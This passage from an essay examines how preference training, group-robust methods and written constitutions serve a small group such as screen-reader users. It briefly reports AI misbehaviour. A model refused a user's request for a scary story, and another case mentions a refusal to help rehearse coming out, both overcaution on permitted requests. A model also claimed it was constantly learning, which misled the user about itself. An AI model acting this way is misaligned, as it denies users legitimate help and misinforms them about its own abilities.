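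For software instructions, a shared default is probably better than relying on disclosure or guessing. An answer that names the icon and lists the keystrokes works for both groups, including people who have told the assistant nothing. The answer is longer, but users who dislike that can ask for a table. This shifts the burden of asking to people whose request reveals nothing sensitive.

A shared default can't settle some conflicts, such as whether answers should be warm or neutral. Asking users which tone they prefer makes sense here, since they can answer without mentioning a disability.

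### Is the worst-off group the right one to follow?

Chakraborty and colleagues' rule depends on which group is worst off, but the labels don't show this. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards leaves that group's predicted choices unchanged but can completely change the rule's result.

In the running example, members prefer the keyboard steps by a gap of 2.20, and other people prefer the table by 0.85. If we ignore the Kullback-Leibler penalty, the rule equalises the two groups' rewards, but the result depends on where each group's zero is set, even though the labels stay the same. If each group's less-liked answer counts as zero, everyone gets the keyboard steps in 28% of replies. The figure is 72% if each group's favourite counts as zero, and 50% if zero is halfway between the two answers.

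Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that the constant is unknown and say their assumption about the form of the reward makes comparisons between groups well defined. But the zero point set by this assumption depends on how a network represents text, which has no clear connection to how well off anyone is.

Developers can instead compare each group with itself. Brodkey and colleagues measure how far a group falls short of its own best mix of answers. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a method that scores each answer relative to the rewards of its own preference group, so a constant added to all of those rewards should cancel out. These approaches avoid relying on the arbitrary zero point of the reward scale, but developers still have to decide how to compare one group's shortfall with another's.

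A tiny, badly measured group can also have a large effect on the whole model. Suppose 70% of the group's members and 70% of everyone else prefer the same answer, but only ten members have judged it. There is a 15% chance that five or fewer of those ten choose it, in which case group-robust training would pull the shared preference down to 50%, even though the two groups agree. If those ten were 1% of the raters in an ordinary average, a five-five split would move the result by only 0.2 percentage points.

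Bad labels are just as dangerous. If the rating page doesn't work with a screen reader and members choose at random between two responses, the model's loss on their choices can't fall below that of a coin toss. Group-robust training would keep the model at 50% on that pair, because any other prediction would raise their loss. If the developer subtracted each group's lowest achievable loss from its actual loss, the model would settle at about 60%, closer to the other raters' 70% but still distorted by the random choices.

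A common way to handle uncertainty, lowering an estimated reward when there are few data behind it, could make this worse. If the developer does this separately for each group, the least-studied group will tend to look worst off and so gain the most influence. Collecting enough data to identify the worst-off group can also be expensive. In Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis, the number of labels that guarantees a correct identification grows with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ measures how different the groups are, so halving Δ multiplies that number by 16.

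The defenders' best reply is that developers should respond to these problems by collecting better data rather than ignoring the group. With a sample of 400 members instead of ten, the chance of measuring a preference held by 70% of the group as 50% or less is negligible. Shared features can also help, and the developer can limit each group's weight until that group has enough reliable labels.

More data doesn't solve the problem of choosing the groups. If the developer compares disabled users with everyone else, the earlier figures give a 66.4% preference for the table among disabled users and 70% among the others. The worst-off group then prefers the table, and its average hides the preference of the screen-reader users in it. If the developer compares screen-reader users with everyone else, the same training method gives a tie.

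Defining more groups reduces the risk of missing one but makes the lowest score less reliable. If every group has the same true agreement rate and each estimate has a standard error of 5 points, the lowest estimate will on average be about 3 points too low with two groups and about 9 points too low with 20. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), which studies attempts to improve prompts, also treats the number of groups and the choice of the lowest one as selections that affect worst-group results. A developer should fix the groups in advance, based on what people need in order to use an answer, and measure any improvement on new data.

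The remaining objection is moral, because the rule gives the worst-off group absolute priority, however small its gain and however large the loss to everyone else. Suppose a group finds any long text difficult, and shorter answers would help it slightly but remove details that all other users need. As long as the group stayed worst off, the rule would favour shortening the answers. Defenders can reply that adding up small benefits across many people is how a rare group loses. They might say that slightly neater layouts, for any number of people, don't make up for someone being unable to use an app.

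That reply is convincing when members can't use an answer at all, but weak when they like it slightly less. The minimum standard described earlier, which rules out answers that don't work for members, reflects this difference better than the worst-off rule. Testing whether someone can carry out a set of instructions doesn't require comparing one group's reward with another's. Tone is harder to assess because there is no similar test of whether an answer is warm enough.

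## Representing the group through written principles and AI feedback

A developer can write the minimum standard from the previous section as a sentence, such as "Choose the response that someone could follow without seeing the screen or using a mouse." A language model can then use that sentence to label the preferred answer in every pair about software. The keyboard steps can then tie with the table even if screen-reader users supply less than a third of the labels. But someone has to get the sentence adopted, and the model has to apply it correctly.

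### From a sentence to a label

To label the pair in the running example, a program gives the labelling model the question about notification settings, the table of options (A), the keyboard steps (B) and the principle. It prompts the model to choose the answer that fits the principle better and records the probabilities of the replies "A" and "B". Suppose these are 15% and 85%. The reward model is trained on them as if 15% of a crowd had chosen A, so the fitted score gap is ln(0.15 / 0.85) = −1.73, compared with 0.82 with the human raters. The calculation does not use the group's share of users.

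If the developer mixes AI labels with human ones, B ties with A once the labelling model supplies about 36% of the labels on such pairs. Recruiting enough group members to supply a similar share would be very expensive, while AI labels cost little.

The wording of a principle affects which users it helps. A principle that begins "If the user says they rely on a screen reader" does nothing for people who don't mention it. Without that condition, the principle protects them too, but sighted users who like the table no longer get it. If the candidate responses include the answer that names the icon and lists the keystrokes, sighted users lose only a little brevity.

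An AI model that labels answers according to a principle can only choose among the candidates it is given. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, partly addresses this limit by having the model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a principle before any labelling starts. The rewriting could add keyboard steps to an answer that lacks them, if the model knows the right keystrokes.

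Constitutional AI also has a feature that could undo most of the benefit for a rare group. For each comparison, the program draws one principle at random from the list. With 75 principles, each comes up in 1.3% of comparisons. If the one about screen readers gives A a 15% chance and the other 74 give it 70%, the average is

74/75 × 0.70 + 1/75 × 0.15 = 0.693

or 69.3%, almost exactly what the group got when it made up 1% of the raters. This is the pessimistic case, because a principle about being helpful might also favour the keyboard steps when the prompt mentions a screen reader. A developer can avoid the problem by first checking which principles are relevant to a prompt, and then applying those every time.

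### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained what they believe was the first language model to follow principles that members of the public wrote together. This constitution was later used to judge the DemPO models.

A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers accepted only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without this filter had attracted more spam. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements. After 30 votes, they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The researchers supplied 21 starting statements and removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant entries, which left 275.

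An algorithm then sorted the participants into two clusters according to how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement by

group-aware consensus = share of cluster 1 that agrees × share of cluster 2 that agrees

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in the constitution Anthropic had published in 2023. The cut-off score was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both clusters needed about 85% support in each. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which left 75 clauses.

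Clause 14 combines three submitted statements and favours the response that is "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with ...". Anthropic's 2023 list had four clauses about people from non-Western or less industrialised backgrounds and none that mentioned disability.

The adoption of clause 14 is good evidence for writing principles instead of counting votes on answers. Someone who prefers the table for their own use can still agree that an assistant should be accessible to disabled people, but they can't express that by choosing between two answers.

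### What the disability clause changed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. On BBQ, the stereotype test described earlier, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories. The difference was comparatively large for disability, although they show it only in a chart, without exact numbers. They suggest that the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility may explain it. The public model and the Anthropic model scored about the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and human raters found them about equally helpful.

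Clause 14 may have had little to do with the result. The whole constitution changed at once and bias fell in every category, which suggests a more general cause. Several of the public clauses promote objectivity or discourage answering without high confidence. These would make a model more likely to reply that the answer can't be determined, which is the correct reply to BBQ's ambiguous items. The public model also declined more often to give an opinion on political questions. Training a third model on the same list without clause 14 would show how much the clause contributed.

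The training probably did little to make ordinary answers easier for disabled people to use. Huang and colleagues applied the principles to answers to harmful prompts, and both models learned helpfulness from the same human preference data. So clause 14 probably never affected a choice between a table and keyboard steps, and the raters who judged ordinary answers had the same influence as before.

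Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how well the model followed each clause, but in some of their examples a single clause seems to have had a strong effect. One clause favours the "least scary" response. When a user requested a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the other model wrote one. Another favours responses that suggest learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied that it was constantly learning and improving, which was misleading because it didn't learn from its conversations. A clause about accessibility could fail in the same way, by teaching a model to say that its instructions work with every screen reader.

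### How a statement that matters to 1% drops out

A precise statement about disability may not win the wide support that a general one can. Suppose a participant proposes that the AI should give a keyboard shortcut whenever it tells someone to click. All the screen-reader users agree, as do 75% of everyone else. The rest press "pass" because they have never needed a shortcut. Nobody votes against the statement, but it scores about 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56 and misses the cut-off.

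Members' votes hardly affect the score. If 1% of the participants used screen readers, the group would have about ten members. Each of the 275 statements received about 139 votes on average, so only one or two members would have voted on any given statement.

Multiplying the clusters' shares protects a minority only if the algorithm identifies it as a cluster. Here it found two clusters, of 708 and 386 people, which add up to slightly more than the reported total of 1,002. Ten screen-reader users would be grouped with other people in these clusters. Even with their own cluster, they could only veto statements. They could block the statement that the AI should always use tables, but they could not raise the score of the statement about shortcuts, which would stay at 0.56 because their unanimous support multiplies it by 1.

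*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose govern everyone. The 85% requirement is stricter than a majority, which makes it harder for a small group to get anything adopted. It also favours statements that don't require other people to give anything up. One of the researchers' starting statements was that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, but it is not among the 75 clauses. That statement would have given the model a rule for conflicts between groups' needs. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such conflicts, since clause 14 doesn't specify how much accessibility should count against, for example, the concise answers requested in clause 17.

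Moderators can delete a statement about a need before anyone votes on it. The researchers deleted statements that a constitution couldn't put into practice, such as one asking for knowledge of all current events. A moderator might delete "The AI should work with my screen reader" for the same reason, assuming it is about the app. But the request is also partly about the answers, which can be easy or hard to use with a screen reader.

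### Letting the group write its own rules

A developer can instead ask the group directly. Bergman, Marchal and colleagues did this in 2024 with STELA, a method for finding out which norms a community wants AI to follow. According to *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), they held deliberative focus groups with underrepresented communities in the United States. In a focus group of ten screen-reader users, other users can't outvote them, and members can explain to one another why an answer failed. Huang and colleagues also recommend adding deliberation to their method and showing participants examples of a model's behaviour, since people may agree on a principle but disagree on what it requires.

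Smith and colleagues came close to producing such rules when they asked disabled people to correct ableist phrases. A developer could also ask what general instruction would have prevented each phrase.

The developer could have 400 members vote on the draft rules to find out how widely they share the needs that ten people described. If 90% want keyboard steps, the developer can safely adopt that rule for the group. If members split 55 to 45 on whether answers should sound warm, either rule would be wrong for at least 45% of them, so the assistant should let users choose.

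Members are the best judges of whether they can follow an answer, but a rule that applies to everyone also makes other people's answers longer. The group can therefore reasonably write the rule, while the developer or a wider public decides how much extra length to accept. Asking the wider public whether the rule is needed would bring back the 85% problem.

### What people write in their own words

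PRISM participants also wrote principles. Before rating any answers, they were asked to instruct an AI model how to behave, in two to five sentences. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed all 1,500 responses, which averaged 40 words. One researcher sorted the responses into about 50 values, and a second independently coded a tenth of the responses. The two agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49), so the study's percentages are approximate.

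Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources or expert consensus, while others wanted every side of an argument or views that experts reject. The word "accessible" is just as ambiguous. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a study of AI in education in which participants in Nigeria, Germany and Japan all valued accessibility, but those in Nigeria took it to mean good output and those in Germany and Japan took it to mean personalisation. A labelling model also has to use one meaning or another when it applies clause 14.

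Participants could also state conditions in free text, writing that the AI should do something by default, only on request or never. A comparison can't record "Give me keyboard steps unless I ask for a table", because the rater can only pick one of the answers shown. Of the people who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 131 were in favour, 76 were against and 22 had mixed feelings. Majority rule would decide against a third of them, so this too is better left to the user.

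Some needs would be very unlikely to turn up in a comparison. One participant described a model's refusal to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. Another wanted an AI that would "understand me when I have a difficult time explaining my needs". This participant could have a speech or learning disability, or could just find AI frustrating.

People's choices can contradict their principles. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of these responses contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. A blind rater who prefers a confident list of invented shortcuts would be doing the same. A written principle in favour of accuracy could correct for this, but only if the labelling model can distinguish real shortcuts from invented ones.

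Sorting responses into categories and counting them can again hide a rare group's requests. The researchers' categories deliberately leave out details such as brevity or style of language, so a request for keyboard steps would probably be counted under a broad category such as "utility". If 1% of participants used screen readers, a developer could read their 15 responses, about 600 words in total, in a few minutes. But the developer would have to know which 15 to read, and PRISM didn't ask about disability. Some participants asked AI to avoid ableism, although Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale don't report how many.

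The responses also reflect whatever came to mind first. People may leave out things that already work well for them, or needs that no assistant has ever met. To learn about unmet needs, a developer should ask members what they have given up trying to do, as well as what they want.

### Whether the labelling model applies the rule

In the running example, the keyboard steps can win overall even if the labelling model makes mistakes. Suppose it picks them 90% of the time when it recognises that someone may need them, and 30% of the time otherwise. The two answers tie if it recognises the need in a third of the comparisons. If it does so in 80%, the keyboard steps win 78% of the comparisons.

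A labelling model's mistakes will be systematic, however. It will usually notice the words "screen reader" but may miss "I can't find the button you mean". Ten human raters who misunderstand a rule in different ways partly cancel one another's errors, but a single model tends to make the same error every time. 50,000 labels can therefore repeat the same mismeasurement and make it look like a firm preference.

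The problem is worst when a principle depends on judgment. Language models rank ableist comments differently than disabled people do, so a model told to "Choose the less ableist response" would apply its own idea of ableism. A more specific rule, such as "Don't praise a disabled person for doing something ordinary", leaves less to the model's judgment. But it would have suited the American participants in Phutane and Vashistha's study better than the Indian ones, who tended to find such praise encouraging. Rules about instructions are easier to make both specific and widely acceptable. For example, the model can tell whether a step relies on seeing an icon just by reading the step.

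*C3AI* (2025) cites research in which a few general principles were enough to make a model fairly harmless, while specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour. It adds that researchers had yet to study how closely a trained model follows individual principles in its constitution. The closest evidence on disability comes from NDBench, where explicit instructions changed the advice on masking far more than naming the user's condition did. Those instructions were in the prompt, though, and a rule used in training might have a weaker effect.

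Before training anything, a developer can test the labelling model by comparing its labels with members' choices on the same pairs. The audit is the same as for a reward model and needs about as many people. It is a good use of members' time because one audit can reveal a flaw that would otherwise affect every AI label.

The developer should then train two models, one with the rule and one without, and ask members to carry out each model's instructions. If the rule raised the success rate from 60% to 80%, about 82 attempts with each model would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, provided a different member made each attempt.

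### What developers' current documents say

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. The company announced on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, that it had reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. None of these values refers to a particular group. Care is probably the most relevant, and it includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

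OpenAI's Model Spec now explains in more detail how a model should use earlier conversations and saved memories. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises the advice as adjusting to what the model knows about the user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. This should help a blind user who has told the assistant about their screen reader, because they could get keyboard instructions in later conversations without explaining again.

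Written principles do less for users who have told the assistant nothing about themselves. OpenAI has retired most of its detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer. Without a written rule or any information about the user, the model will probably use the style it learned in training, which the majority's preferences helped to shape.

The Spec is also relevant to the autistic user who asked how to act more normal at work. It warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants, and says the model should raise points the user may have overlooked but leave the decision to them. Here, that would mean mentioning the downsides of masking and then answering the question. The NDBench instruction never to advise masking would rule out that answer.

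OpenAI writes guidance for particular groups. In August 2026, it clarified the Spec's principles on how models should relate to teenagers, according to its *Model Release Notes*. A sentence about people who can't see the screen could be a default. Mowshowitz explains that users can explicitly override some of the Spec's principles, while its guidelines are weaker and can give way to context alone. A default that requires an explicit override would be better here, because the model would then drop the keystrokes only when a user asked it to, and not because it had guessed that the user could see.

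Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's current constitution for Claude with OpenAI's rules of action. A constitution that emphasises character could help with needs that nobody thought to list, since the model doesn't have to find a matching clause. But it relies even more on the model recognising the need, and outsiders would find it harder to check than a rule that every instruction must work from the keyboard.
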